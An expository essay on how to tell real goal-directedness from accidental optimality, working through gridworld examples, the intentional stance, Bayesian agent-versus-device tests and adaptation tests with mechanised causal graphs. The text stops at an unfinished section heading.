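# Telling agency from accidental goal-directedness in simple decision systems

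## What separates acting for a goal from happening to serve it

Philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers use "goal-directedness" to mean doing things because of what they lead to. Good results alone do not establish it. A rock of exactly the right size can lodge in a pipe and stop the water, but it is not there for the sake of stopping water. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) call such a rock accidentally optimal and contrast it with a firm that sets its price to maximise profit. The firm would probably change its price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, whereas the rock would stay the same size if the pipe were widened.

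Kenton and colleagues ask what must be true of a system, beyond good results, for it to choose as it does for the sake of those results. They ask because an AI system that competently pursues a goal may keep pursuing it in situations its designers never anticipated. The question is older than computers. In *The Principles of Psychology*, a textbook he finished in 1890, James (1918) compared iron filings near a magnet with Romeo near Juliet. If a card covers the magnet's poles, the filings press against it forever, though a short detour around its edge would bring them to the magnet. If a wall separates the lovers, Romeo climbs it. Romeo will vary his path as much as he needs to reach a fixed end, while the filings follow a fixed path and reach the magnet only if nothing happens to be in the way.

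James took this choice of means to a future end as his mark of mind, and he knew that usefulness could be a poor guide to it. Digestion and plant growth serve the organism very well, yet most people attribute them to automatic machinery. He also reported that a headless frog will wipe acid off its right knee with its right foot and, if that foot is amputated, will often use the left one instead. Pflüger and Lewes, whom James discusses, argued that a mere trigger mechanism would only have swung the stump, so the leg must have moved for the purpose of wiping. They may be right, but a spinal cord with a second reflex that fires when the first brings no relief would produce the same movements. Getting round one obstacle is evidence of a goal, but fairly weak evidence when a simple mechanism could have done it too.

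### A mouse on three squares

A gridworld is a small world of squares in which a system moves one step at a time, which makes the problem simple enough to work out with arithmetic. Kenton and colleagues use one with three squares in a row, a mouse in the middle and cheese at one end. The mouse can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves in the direction it aimed for with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise.

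A policy, or decision rule, specifies the system's action, or the probability of each action, for whatever it observes. This mouse observes nothing before it moves, so its policy is "go right", "go left" or some mixture of the two. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is for the supposed goal, here 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it does not. Expected utility is the average utility, weighted by the probability of each outcome. A mouse that aims right gets the cheese if it moves right and the cheese is there (0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675), or if it slips left and the cheese is there (0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025), so its expected utility is 0.70. Aiming left has an expected utility of 0.30.

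If we replace the mouse with a clockwork toy that can only aim right, the toy also reaches the cheese in 70% of trials. The toy has a fixed rule, meaning a policy that stays the same when the effects of actions or the goal's location change. As long as p and q don't change, no number of trials will distinguish the toy from a mouse that goes right because the cheese is usually there.

A fixed rule can be much less crude than this. Suppose the system can smell, and its rule is "go towards the smell of cheese". It will go left on some days and right on others, and it will look far more like Romeo than like the filings. But it is still following a single rule, and if the floor reversed every move, that rule would take it away from the cheese every time.

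### Changing a thing and watching it

A causal graph represents each variable in a system as a node, with an arrow from one node to another where the first variable directly affects the second. For the mouse, an arrow runs from its choice to its new position, and another from its position to whether it gets the cheese. An intervention is a deliberate change to one part of a system, made to see what else changes. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering when an agent is present in a system*, a plain-language companion to their paper, explain that experimenters can find arrows by intervening on one variable and checking whether a second responds while all the others are held fixed.

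Watching a system is easier than intervening on it, but it leaves too many explanations open. A logbook might show that the mouse nearly always goes right and the cheese is nearly always on the right. The cheese's usual place may have shaped the mouse's habit, a keeper may have begun leaving cheese where the mouse already tended to go, or a breeder may have selected right-turning mice and built the maze to suit them. If an experimenter now moves the cheese to the left for reasons unrelated to the mouse, the keeper and the breeder can't explain why the mouse would follow it. A mouse that comes to prefer the left after a run of such trials has a rule that depends on where the cheese is. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) make a similar point about medicine in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, where they note that probabilities alone do not show that disease causes symptoms rather than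 the reverse.

Repeated trials are needed because a system can only respond to a change it can learn about. A firm that hasn't yet learned of a change in its customers will keep its old price, so for that week it looks as unresponsive as the rock. Kenton and colleagues include this condition in a formal adaptation test, which changes how actions lead to outcomes and checks whether the system's policy adapts.

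Interventions can also distinguish the results an agent acts for from side effects. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose roughly that an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. If he were guaranteed the money whatever he did, he would no longer want the fire, but he would still want it if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway. Bob therefore intends to get the money but not to destroy the car, even though he foresees and causes both.

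An agent can want an outcome and cause it without having acted for the sake of it. Ward and colleagues retell a case from the philosophical literature in which Louis sets out to kill his uncle, loses control of his car from nerves on the way, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. Louis had the goal, and his driving achieved it, but he did not drive into the man in order to achieve it. The central point of Donald Davidson's essay "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" is that a person can have a reason for an action, and perform the action, without that reason being why they performed it. Davidson concluded that explaining an action by its reason is a kind of causal explanation, since, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* puts his argument, nothing else accounts for the difference between the many reasons we have and the one we acted on. Some philosophers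 still object that acting with an intention involves a purpose that no account of causes captures. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, though, the causal view remains dominant. It is also the view that makes experiments on the question possible, because if a reason is a cause, changing it ought to have some effect.

### Goals that predict and goals that move

Much of the modern discussion goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes as a strategy for predicting what a thing will do. The predictor treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its place in the world and what it ought to want given its purpose, and then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to further its goals. Other strategies predict from physics or, as people do with an alarm clock, from what the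 thing's designers built it to do. Dennett holds that if the intentional strategy works reliably and over a wide range of a thing's behaviour, the thing really does have beliefs and desires, and that there is nothing more to having them.

Dennett himself raised the obvious worry that the lectern in his lecture room behaves exactly as if it believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted above all to stay there. He answers that this description adds no predictive power, because everyone already knew the lectern would do nothing and chose its "desires" to fit. For the same reason, the rock in the pipe does not count as an agent.

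On one reading of this account, a goal is only a useful predictor. Stephen Stich's *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) takes this reading, on which any object counts as an intentional system if we can usefully predict its behaviour by treating it as one. An online essay, *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, concludes that people should stop arguing over whether AI systems "are agents" and instead ask how much sense it makes to consider a given system as one.

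This reading counts too many things as acting for a goal. Dennett recalls that an electrician protecting his water pump from lightning told him that lightning always wants the best way to ground but can be tricked into a second-best path. The remedy was to offer it a better, more obvious path. Describing lightning this way gives a prediction that is useful for protecting pumps, but hardly anyone would conclude that lightning travels for the sake of reaching the ground.

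On the second reading, a goal is a reason that moves the system. Kenton and colleagues take the phrase "moved by reasons" from Dennett and give it a testable meaning: such a system would act differently if it "knew" that the world worked differently. This test has to be read strictly enough to exclude lightning. Lightning takes a new path when the electrician provides one, but the physical law that determines its path stays the same, just as the rule "go towards the smell" stays the same when someone moves the cheese. In the terms of the grid, lightning has a fixed rule that reacts to what it meets.

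Dennett would resist separating the things that really have beliefs and desires from the things we merely find it handy to treat that way, because he thought the sorting would be endless labour. He has a point about rich systems. He observes that as a system's senses and behaviour become more versatile, a change in its environment produces a matching change inside it, so a system that is easy to predict from its goals will usually also adjust when circumstances do. A very simple system can be predictable from a goal without adjusting in this way. "It wants the cheese" and "it goes right" predict the clockwork toy equally well, but only the second describes how the toy works. This is a good reason to study very simple systems, which philosophers have not always done. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, argues that starting from human intentional action makes it difficult to give a positive account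 of more elementary kinds.

Dennett says that adopting the intentional stance is optional but that its success or failure is perfectly objective. Rajcic and Søgaard are more sceptical. They argue that no measure of goal-directedness can claim to be objective, because any such measure only indicates how well some formal model fits the system. They are right that someone has to choose the model, and with it what counts as the system's policy and which changes are worth making. Once those choices are stated, however, whether the policy changed is an ordinary matter of fact, like whether the mouse went left.

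### Whether, which and how well

People who argue about a system's goals are often arguing about different questions: whether it has a goal, which goal it has, and whether it can reach that goal. A test that settles one of these questions may not settle the others.

Suppose a mouse does go right for the sake of something. If the cheese is on the right nine times in ten, the mouse would usually make the same move whether its goal was to get the cheese or to reach the right-hand square. Putting the cheese mostly on the left would separate those two goals, but Rajcic and Søgaard point out that many candidates remain. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and it might or might not still go if it could only eat the cheese later. They argue that telling a goal from a slightly more detailed version of the same goal is very hard in general, and they are surely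 right that no finite set of swaps will rule out every rival, though each swap rules out some. Dennett was prepared to accept that two interpretations of the same creature might fit it about equally well, but he added that there can be a fact about whether they do.

A system's inability to act can also make it impossible to tell whether it has a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard ask the reader to replace the mouse with a stone that craves cheese. The stone cannot move, so its best possible behaviour is identical to random behaviour, and nothing it does could count for or against the craving. MEG measures how much better a supposed goal predicts a policy than random choice does. It is zero for any system that cannot affect the outcome, so a stone that craves cheese and a stone that is indifferent to it get the same score.

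Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to take ability out of the measurement. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and they score it as

(actual result − random result) ÷ (best result within the system's abilities − random result),

with each result an average over chance. One of their tasks asks a language model, an AI system that produces text, to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks, using noisy measurements of each block's height. Suppose that random picking gives 15 cm on average, that a perfect measurer would reach 18, and that this model measures so badly that 17 is the most it could manage. If it averages 17, it scores 1, fully goal-directed, although its towers fall short. If it averages 16, it scores one half, and the missing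 centimetre is down to effort.

When Everitt and colleagues tested models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025, most scored below 1. A model typically estimated a block's height reasonably well when that was its whole task, but much worse when the estimate was one step in building something, often because it stopped measuring too soon. The score assumes a particular goal, so it cannot show which goal a system has. It also compares only results, so a rule that happened to pick the right blocks would score well.

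Everitt and colleagues ran into a version of that last problem with another measure they tried, the number of times a model chose to re-measure a single block. In people, persisting despite diminishing returns is a standard sign of motivation. But a language model that keeps measuring may be working towards a better estimate or may be stuck in a loop, repeating its last output, and the count doesn't distinguish between the two.

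## A recorded path on a grid, explained by a goal or by a reflex

Often the only evidence about a system is a record of what it did. On a grid, the record is a track, which lists the squares the system stood on and the moves it made. Someone who has only the track can't move the cheese to see how the system responds. Every track fits some goal, and a reader can usually find one, so finding one is less informative than it sounds.

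### Why fitting a goal is not enough

Suppose a creature moves left, left, right, left for no reason. If we define a utility function that assigns 1 to that history and 0 to every other, the creature did as well as possible. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the general point that whatever a creature does, it could have a utility function that rates its actual history above all others.

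Knowing the whole policy, and not just one track, doesn't help. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a the next action, and set

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would choose a after h, and 0 otherwise.

The policy collects 1 at every step and any policy that departs from it collects less, so it is optimal for U, whatever the policy is. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) prove a version of this in which an observer attributes both a goal and beliefs to the system. Every system has at least one such interpretation, though it may be trivial. They also show that a goal and a set of beliefs can make a system's policy the only optimal one exactly when the policy is deterministic. For example, if tossing a coin between left and right is optimal, then always going left is just as good, so the coin toss is not the only optimal policy.

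A utility function that assigns zero to every outcome also fits any behaviour, because it makes every policy optimal. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, and add that an observer can always describe a broken thermostat stuck at 20° as having the goal of setting the room to 20°. They conclude that calling a goal meaningful requires a further principle, such as a preference for simple goals, and that the choice of principle is arbitrary.

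"Arbitrary" seems too strong. U(h, a) fits only because someone chose it to fit, like the desires of Dennett's lectern, so it predicts nothing new. But "It is going to the magenta balloon" takes a few words and predicts moves that the observer hasn't seen yet. This suggests that we can give an explanation by goals some content either by penalizing complicated goals or by comparing it with an explanation that mentions no goal.

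### Agents and devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) call a system a device when we describe it by listing what it does in each situation, and an agent when we describe it by a goal that its actions serve. We can describe any system either way, so they ask which description better predicts the recorded path.

On the device side there are many possible rules, so Orseau and colleagues average over them. If d is one such rule and w_d is the weight it has before any evidence comes in, then

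M_d = sum over all d of w_d × P(actions | d),

where P(actions | d) is the probability that rule d gives to the recorded actions, given what the system observed at each step.

On the agent side, they take a goal u and work out the best action at every square. They then suppose that the system takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε, so that a small ε means a system that nearly always does the best thing for its goal. Say there are four possible moves, only one of them is best at each step, and k of the T recorded moves were best. Since nobody knows ε, they average over every value from 0 to 1, which gives

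P(actions | u) = (1/3)^(T − k) × k! (T − k)! / (T + 1)!

The agent hypothesis is then an average over goals, each with its own prior weight:

M_g = sum over all u of w_u × P(actions | u).

If "agent" and "device" start out equally likely, Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives

P(agent | track) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

Because M_g is an average over every goal on the list, we can't choose the best-fitting goal after seeing the track and ignore the rest. Each goal that predicts the track badly lowers the average, so a long list of possible goals carries a penalty.

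The weights can also favour simplicity. In the theoretical part of the paper, a rule or goal whose description takes ℓ bits gets the weight 2^(−ℓ), so ten extra bits cut the weight by a factor of about a thousand. A utility that spells out every move would therefore get a very small weight. However, a sufficiently long device description can include a complete planner, which lets a device imitate any agent with a fixed number of extra bits. The advantage of "agent" over "device" can never exceed that number of bits, however long the track.

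Orseau and colleagues therefore consider penalizing devices for computing time as well, which heavily penalizes a built-in planner. But agents still receive no penalty for planning, so everything may now look like an agent. To correct this, they suggest doubling the penalty for each bit of the goal. The correction is reasonable, but it shows how much the answer can depend on the prior, and they call the resulting probability subjective.

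### Six tracks among the balloons

Orseau and colleagues built a gridworld with walls and four balloons, coloured red, green, blue and magenta, and steered a triangle around it. The agent hypothesis had four equally weighted goals, one for each balloon. A device could react only to its last move and to what was in front of it, which might be a wall, an empty square or one of the balloons. That makes 4 × 6 = 24 contexts. With four possible moves in each, there are 4^24 deterministic devices, more than a hundred trillion.

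The experiments also allowed devices to be erratic. Each context had its own unknown odds for the four moves, and the calculation averaged over all possible odds. If the system was in a context n times and made the four moves n₁, n₂, n₃ and n₄ times, that context contributes a factor of

3! × n₁! n₂! n₃! n₄! / (n + 3)!

and M_d is the product of these factors.

The scores below are −ln M_d and −ln M_g, so a lower score means a better prediction. A gap of g between them corresponds to odds of e^g to 1.

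| Track | Device score | Agent score | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| To the blue balloon by a slow route | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Changing goals on the way | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, slightly |

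The direct run to the magenta balloon favours "agent" by about 940 to 1. The route to the blue balloon took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, but it favours "agent" even more strongly, by nearly 100,000 to 1. Orseau and colleagues explain that the difficulty of reaching the blue balloon outweighs the wasted steps.

In the fifth track, the triangle sets off towards one balloon but turns towards the green one before reaching it. The agent hypothesis therefore allows the supposed agent to change its goal at step t with probability 1/(t + 1). Without that allowance, the agent score was 92.14 and the device explanation won, so the moves look goal-directed rather than reflexive only if the goal can change.

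The wall-turner raises a similar doubt. Orseau and colleagues argue that people are less tempted to say the wall-turner "wants to avoid walls" once they see how short its reflex is: turn right when there is a wall in front. They are probably right, but the agent hypothesis included only goals of reaching balloons, and none involving walls.

For the random walker, the method gives "device" a probability of 0.92, but neither a goal nor a reflex explains the moves well. Giving each of the four moves a probability of one quarter would score 100 × ln 4 = 138.6, which is better than either explanation. The posterior only compares the two hypotheses and can't show that both are poor, so 0.92 means only that the reflex explains the moves a little less badly than the goal does.

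*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) compares goals with chance rather than with reflexes. Its score is the probability of getting a policy by choosing rewards at random and finding a near-optimal policy for them, divided by the probability of getting it by choosing a policy at random. Xu and Rivera generated 10,000 small worlds with ten states each, solved half of them, gave the other half random policies, and trained a classifier to tell the two kinds of policy apart. The most useful feature was whether a policy stayed where it was, which the policies rated more goal-directed did less often. The score may well separate purposeful movement from noise, but it doesn't help with the clockwork toy, because a reflex that happened to be good for many rewards would score as highly as a planner.

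### A worked example with four arms

The effect of moving the goal is easier to follow in a maze small enough for mental arithmetic, such as a cross with a centre square and four arms, each one square long. Clockwise, the arms hold cheese, water, a nest and a lamp. Between trials, someone may rotate all four items together by one or more quarter turns, so there are four possible arrangements. The system starts in the centre, sees the arrangement and makes one move.

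"Agent" and "device" each have a prior probability of 1/2. An agent has one of four goals (the cheese, the water, the nest or the lamp), each with weight 1/4, and always goes to it. A device has a table with one direction for each arrangement. There are 4^4 = 256 such tables, each with weight 1/256. For simplicity, neither the agent nor the device makes mistakes.

On the first trial the cheese is on the right and the system goes right. One in four goals and one in four tables predict this, so the probability of "agent" stays at one half. It stays there even if the cheese remains on the right and the system keeps going right for another thousand trials. It changes only when someone turns the set and the system follows the cheese.

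| Arrangements seen | M_g | M_d | P(agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1/64 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1/256 | 0.985 |

The goal "reach the cheese" predicts the move in every new arrangement without further assumptions. Under the device hypothesis, the table must also contain the correct entry for each new arrangement, and only a quarter of the tables that match the moves so far do. A longer track helps distinguish the two hypotheses here because it includes new arrangements.

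The second arrangement rules out the agent explanation for a clockwork toy that always goes right. A quarter turn clockwise puts the cheese at the bottom and the lamp on the right, so the toy has now gone to the cheese once and to the lamp once. No single goal predicts both moves, so the probability of "agent" drops to zero. It would drop less if the example allowed for mistakes or changes of goal.

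### Two objections from Kenton and colleagues

Kenton and colleagues read the method of Orseau and colleagues as a test of compression, in which a system is an agent if a goal gives a shorter description of its behaviour than a list of its moves does. Their first objection is that a goal can't shorten the description in very simple settings. If a system makes one choice between two options, its policy is already about as short as a description can be.

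The formulas support the objection. Suppose the mouse on three icy squares, for which right is the better direction, goes right in k out of T trials, and each trial is a fresh start in the same context. With two possible moves, the agent hypothesis with cheese as its goal and the device hypothesis both give this record a probability of k! (T − k)! / (T + 1)!. The probability of "agent" therefore stays at one half, however many trials there are and whatever the mouse does. The objection doesn't affect the balloon results, but it rules out the method for the smallest systems, where the answer would be easiest to check by other means.

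The second, more fundamental objection is that a compression test considers only what a system actually does. It may therefore count something as an agent because its outputs happen to be optimal for its inputs, just as the rock happens to be the right size to block the pipe.

In the maze with four arms, a record in which the goal moves helps a good deal to rule out crude accidents, since the second arrangement eliminates every "always go this way" table. But one of the 256 tables has the entries "right when the cheese is on the right, down when it is at the bottom", and so on. This fixed rule makes the same moves as a cheese-seeking agent in every arrangement. Only its low prior weight counts against it, so once the system has met all four arrangements, the odds against it stay at 64 to 1 however long the record gets.

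Those odds are a fair measure of luck if the table was chosen at random, but real tables seldom are. An engineer who wanted the system to find cheese would write in exactly the right entries, and a breeder could arrive at them by keeping only the animals that ate. In either case, a prior of 1/256 is wrong. If the path follows the cheese everywhere, the cheese very likely influenced how the rule came about, but the engineer may have taken account of the cheese rather than the system.

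Orseau and colleagues might accept all this. They say that a description in terms of goals can suit a system even if it is entirely reactive. Their example is the policy network of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, which plays at a high level even without searching ahead. Described as a device, the network is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while the description "it wants to win at Go" is very short. This seems sound as an account of which description is best, but it leaves open whether the network would choose differently if its moves had different effects.

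Abel and colleagues would say that the dispute depends on what counts as adapting. The cheese table adapts in the sense that its move changes with the arrangement, and it is fixed in the sense that it always gives the same move for the same arrangement. Both descriptions are correct, but if the floor began to reverse every move, only a system that could learn about the reversal would start aiming the other way. A record that included such a reversal would be better evidence than any number of new cheese positions. Most records don't include one, so Kenton and colleagues make the change deliberately in their adaptation test.

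One could also look inside the system. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes checking whether a system's internal states change as beliefs should under Bayes' rule, and whether it acts optimally on those beliefs for some goal. This check requires more than a recorded path, and it may not give a unique answer either. McGregor and colleagues caution that there is rarely only one way to treat a system as if it were an agent.

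### Finding an agent that nobody has labelled

So far we have assumed that the system on the grid and its actions are already specified. Biehl and Polani (2015), in *Apparent actions and apparent goal-directedness*, instead consider an observer who has a memory and sees only a sequence of observations. If the same observation, with the same memory, is followed by different observations on different occasions, the observer suspects a hidden cause and counts an "apparent action". The amount of apparent action is the conditional entropy H(S′ | S, M), the uncertainty about the next observation S′ that remains when the observer knows the present observation S and the memory M. Apparent goal-directedness is the amount by which a standard compression program shortens the sequence.

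Biehl and Polani require both unpredictability and pattern, which excludes some paths that compress well. The path of a thrown ball compresses very well, but an observer who remembers the ball's previous position can predict the next one, so the ball shows no apparent actions. A speck of dust jostled by molecules moves unpredictably but with almost no pattern. A thief trying combinations on a safe shows both, since he never tries the same one twice.

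An icy floor is enough to make the two tests unreliable. The clockwork toy always aims right, but it slips and ends up on the left in one trial out of four. The observer can't predict which trials those will be, and a long sequence with three rights to every left can be compressed, so the toy passes both tests. A mouse that went straight to visible cheese and never slipped would fail, because the observer could predict its moves.

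Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026), in *Artificial Empathy*, try to learn from a scene without labelled actions by using one trained agent as a guide to what agents are like. They train agents on two games on a 15-by-15 grid. In one, the agent collects three pieces of food, and in the other, it has to reach the lower-left edge. A third system, the observer, starts with a copy of the food agent's networks. It then watches the edge agent, without being told that agent's actions, while a decoy wanders at random on the same grid.

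The observer learns by predicting the next state of the grid on the assumption that an agent chose what happened. One penalty keeps its networks close to those of the food-game agent, and another pushes it to favor definite actions over spreading probability across all of them. To test what it had learned, Kuhn and colleagues had it play the edge game. After 35 episodes, averaged over five runs, it did far better than a random walk and came close to the agent it had watched. They infer that it must have learned to tell the agent from the decoy, because random wandering is hard to predict when treated as the choices of something like a food-seeker.

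This is a real advance on methods that must start from a list of someone's observations and actions, though Kuhn and colleagues present it only as a demonstration of feasibility. They chose the guide by hand to resemble the agent it was meant to recognise, and they haven't yet tried scenes with several agents. They also used the easiest decoy they could have picked. A decoy running in circles would be a much harder test, because its movement is predictable even though it has no balloon, food or edge to reach. The edge also stayed still during the game, so a reflex that only stepped down and left would have reached it too, and the observer would presumably have learned to imitate that reflex just as well.

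## A mouse on ice with cheese that may be moved

To find out whether the mouse would go left if left became the better move, we have to make left the better move and watch. The three icy squares that Kenton and colleagues use suit this test well, because we can work out beforehand what a cheese-seeking mouse should do under any conditions.

The earlier sum for a mouse that aims right works for any values of p (the chance that it moves where it aimed) and q (the chance that the cheese is on the right):

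P(cheese | aims right) = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

To see what drives this number, write p = 1/2 + a and q = 1/2 + b, where a and b are negative if p and q are below one half. Then

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = (1/2 + a)(1/2 + b) + (1/2 − a)(1/2 − b) = 1/2 + 2ab,

or, in the original terms, 1/2 + 2(p − 1/2)(q − 1/2). With p = 0.75 and q = 0.9, this comes to 1/2 + 2 × 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.70. On any given trial exactly one of the two aims would bring the mouse to the cheese, so aiming left succeeds in the remaining 0.30.

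Only the sign of ab matters for the choice. The mouse should aim right if p and q are both above one half or both below it, and left if one is above and the other below. When both are below, the floor usually reverses the mouse's moves and the cheese is usually on the left, so aiming right gives it the better chance of reaching the cheese.

The table compares a mouse that always finds the better aim with the clockwork toy.

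| Setting | Better aim | Adapting mouse | Clockwork toy |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.75, q = 0.9 | Right | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| p = 0.25, q = 0.9 | Left | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| p = 0.75, q = 0.1 | Left | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| p = 0.25, q = 0.1 | Right | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Across the four settings, the toy averages 50%, the same as a mouse choosing at random. It scored 70% in the original setting because of the setting itself.

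### Changes that can tell the two apart

On the ice, the adaptation test means changing p or q and checking whether the mouse's policy changes to suit. It is better to change only one at a time. Going straight from the top row of the table to the bottom one changes both the floor and the cheese completely, but the two changes cancel out, so the mouse and the toy both keep aiming right and the test fails to distinguish them.

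A change can also be too small to be informative, because it has to move p or q across one half. Suppose the experimenter sands the ice badly and p drops only from 0.75 to 0.6. Aiming right still succeeds with probability 1/2 + 2 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58, compared with 0.42 for aiming left, so a perfect cheese-seeker does what it did before. A mouse that ignores this change has therefore given no evidence of having a fixed rule.

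If p = 0.5, every aim gets the cheese half the time, wherever the cheese usually is. Keeping the old aim, switching and alternating are all equally good, so nothing the mouse does is informative. The problem is milder close to one half, but it remains. With p and q both at 0.55, aiming right succeeds in 50.5% of trials and aiming left in 49.5%. Even after 10,000 trials, chance alone typically moves a success rate by half a percentage point, so a real mouse is unlikely to find out which aim is better.

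Noise also limits what we can conclude from a few trials. A mouse that aims the wrong way still gets the cheese 30% of the time. With three trials, it succeeds in at least two about 22% of the time, which could mislead an experimenter. With 21 trials, it succeeds in most of them only about 2.6% of the time.

Recording the mouse's aim as well as its results is better still. In the second row of the table, the floor has started to reverse most moves. Before the change, the mouse aimed right and ended up on the right in 75% of trials. Afterwards it aims left and, because it usually slips, still ends up on the right in 75% of trials. The toy keeps aiming right, but now ends up there in only 25% of trials, down from 75%. Someone who recorded only the final squares would conclude that the toy had responded to the change and the mouse had not. Like James's Romeo, the mouse varies its path to keep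 reaching the same end.

The mouse's policy could also match the better aim by luck. A mouse that picked an aim at random for each new setting, and then stuck to it, would match the better aim in all four settings one time in 16. If the experimenter runs through the settings twice, in random order, that falls to one in 256. The random order matters because a mouse that switched sides every week out of habit could otherwise keep matching the better aim if the experimenter also changed the floor every week.

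### Letting the mouse find out

If the experimenter moves the cheese to the left on a single morning, without warning, the mouse and the toy both still aim right. The mouse has had no chance to respond, like the firm that hasn't yet learned of a change in its customers.

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes interventions that players can take into account when choosing their policies from interventions made after they have chosen. In one example, a job market, a worker decides whether to go to university, and the only information a firm's hiring system has is whether the worker went. If someone forces one worker to go after both sides have settled on their policies, the hiring system keeps applying the same policy. If everyone knows in advance that a lottery will decide who goes, the players are in effect playing a slightly different game,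 and the hiring system can stop treating a degree as a sign of hard work.

A mouse can't be told that p or q has changed, so Kenton and colleagues place it on the squares repeatedly and let it revise its policy between trials, using only what happened in earlier ones. The experimenter changes p or q across all trials, waits until the mouse has stopped learning, and then infers its policy from a large number of choices (strictly, infinitely many). Changing q across all trials is an intervention on a mechanism, the rule by which a variable depends on its causes, whereas moving the cheese in one trial is an intervention on a variable's value.

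The mouse may not need to learn much. Its success rate drops from 0.70 to 0.30 whether the floor changes or the cheese changes sides, so a mouse that notices only whether it ate can't tell which has happened. But aiming left is the right response to both. A tally of how often each direction has led to cheese would be enough, as long as the mouse sometimes tries the other direction. A mouse that never did would fail the test for lack of information, even if it wanted the cheese.

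### A graph with mechanisms in it

Kenton and colleagues set out the results in a mechanised causal graph, a variant of one that Hammond and colleagues devised for games. It keeps the three nodes of the mouse's ordinary causal graph (its aim, its position and whether it gets the cheese) and adds a mechanism above each one. These mechanisms are the mouse's policy for its aim, the iciness of the floor (p) for its position, and the cheese's usual place (q) for whether it gets the cheese. An arrow runs down from each mechanism to the node it governs.

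The graph is now complete for the clockwork toy. The mouse's graph also needs two arrows to policy within the upper row, one from iciness and one from the cheese's usual place. We found them by changing p and q and seeing the policy change. These arrows distinguish the mouse from the toy, and an ordinary causal graph cannot represent them.

The arrows between the rules point the opposite way to the arrows below. The mouse's aim affects its position, but the rule that governs its position affects the rule that governs its aim. The causes still came before their effects, in earlier trials that the diagram leaves out. Kenton and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a reward. The reward on the first round depends on how rewards work, and the policy on the second round depends on what happened on the first. If we leave out the first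 round and draw only the general rules, an arrow runs from how rewards work to the policy.

Most work on causality assumes that mechanisms don't affect each other. In the standard example, some countries are much higher than others, but the physical law relating altitude to air temperature is the same in all of them. Kenton and colleagues point out that this assumption fails wherever an agent is present, because an agent's policy depends on how everything downstream of it works. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues give the example of Mr Jones, who runs his sprinkler because it makes the grass green. If someone replaced his grass with a type that needed less water, he would probably water it less.

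### Wanting the cheese or wanting the square

The two arrows into the mouse's policy show that it responds to the floor and to the cheese, but not what it wants. A mouse that only liked the right-hand square would be easy to identify, because it would ignore a change in q. A mouse with mixed motives is harder to identify. Suppose the right-hand square is warm, and the mouse values the cheese at 1 and the warm square at 0.5. With p = 0.75 and q = 0.1, aiming right is worth 0.30 for the cheese plus 0.5 × 0.75 for the warmth, or 0.675 in total. Aiming left is worth 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.825. So this mouse aims left, as the pure cheese-seeker does, and the two also choose the same aim in each of the other three settings.

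To tell the two mice apart, Kenton and colleagues cut the link between the mouse's position and whether it gets the cheese. For example, the experimenter could toss a coin after each trial and hand over the cheese if it lands heads, wherever the mouse is. The mouse has to be able to learn of this change, as with any other change to a mechanism. Then the experimenter changes p again. The pure cheese-seeker now has no reason to adjust its aim to the floor. The mouse that likes the warmth still aims right when the floor mostly sends it the way it aims, and left when the floor mostly sends it the opposite way.

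A terminal edge is an arrow between mechanisms that survives this kind of cut, which shows that the policy responds to a variable for its own sake rather than for what it leads to. Kenton and colleagues explain that the arrow from the cheese's usual place to the policy must survive, because the cheese leads to nothing else in this graph. The arrow from iciness to the policy disappears for the pure cheese-seeker, which cares about its position only as a means to the cheese. For the other mouse both arrows are terminal, so its position counts as one of the things it wants.

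A more carefully chosen q would also have distinguished these two mice. At q = 0.4 the cheese-seeker goes left, but for the other mouse the slightly higher chance of cheese there isn't worth giving up the warmth. To pick that value, though, the experimenter would have to know roughly how much the mouse valued the warmth, whereas cutting the link requires no such guess.

### Acting for a reason or being wired to match

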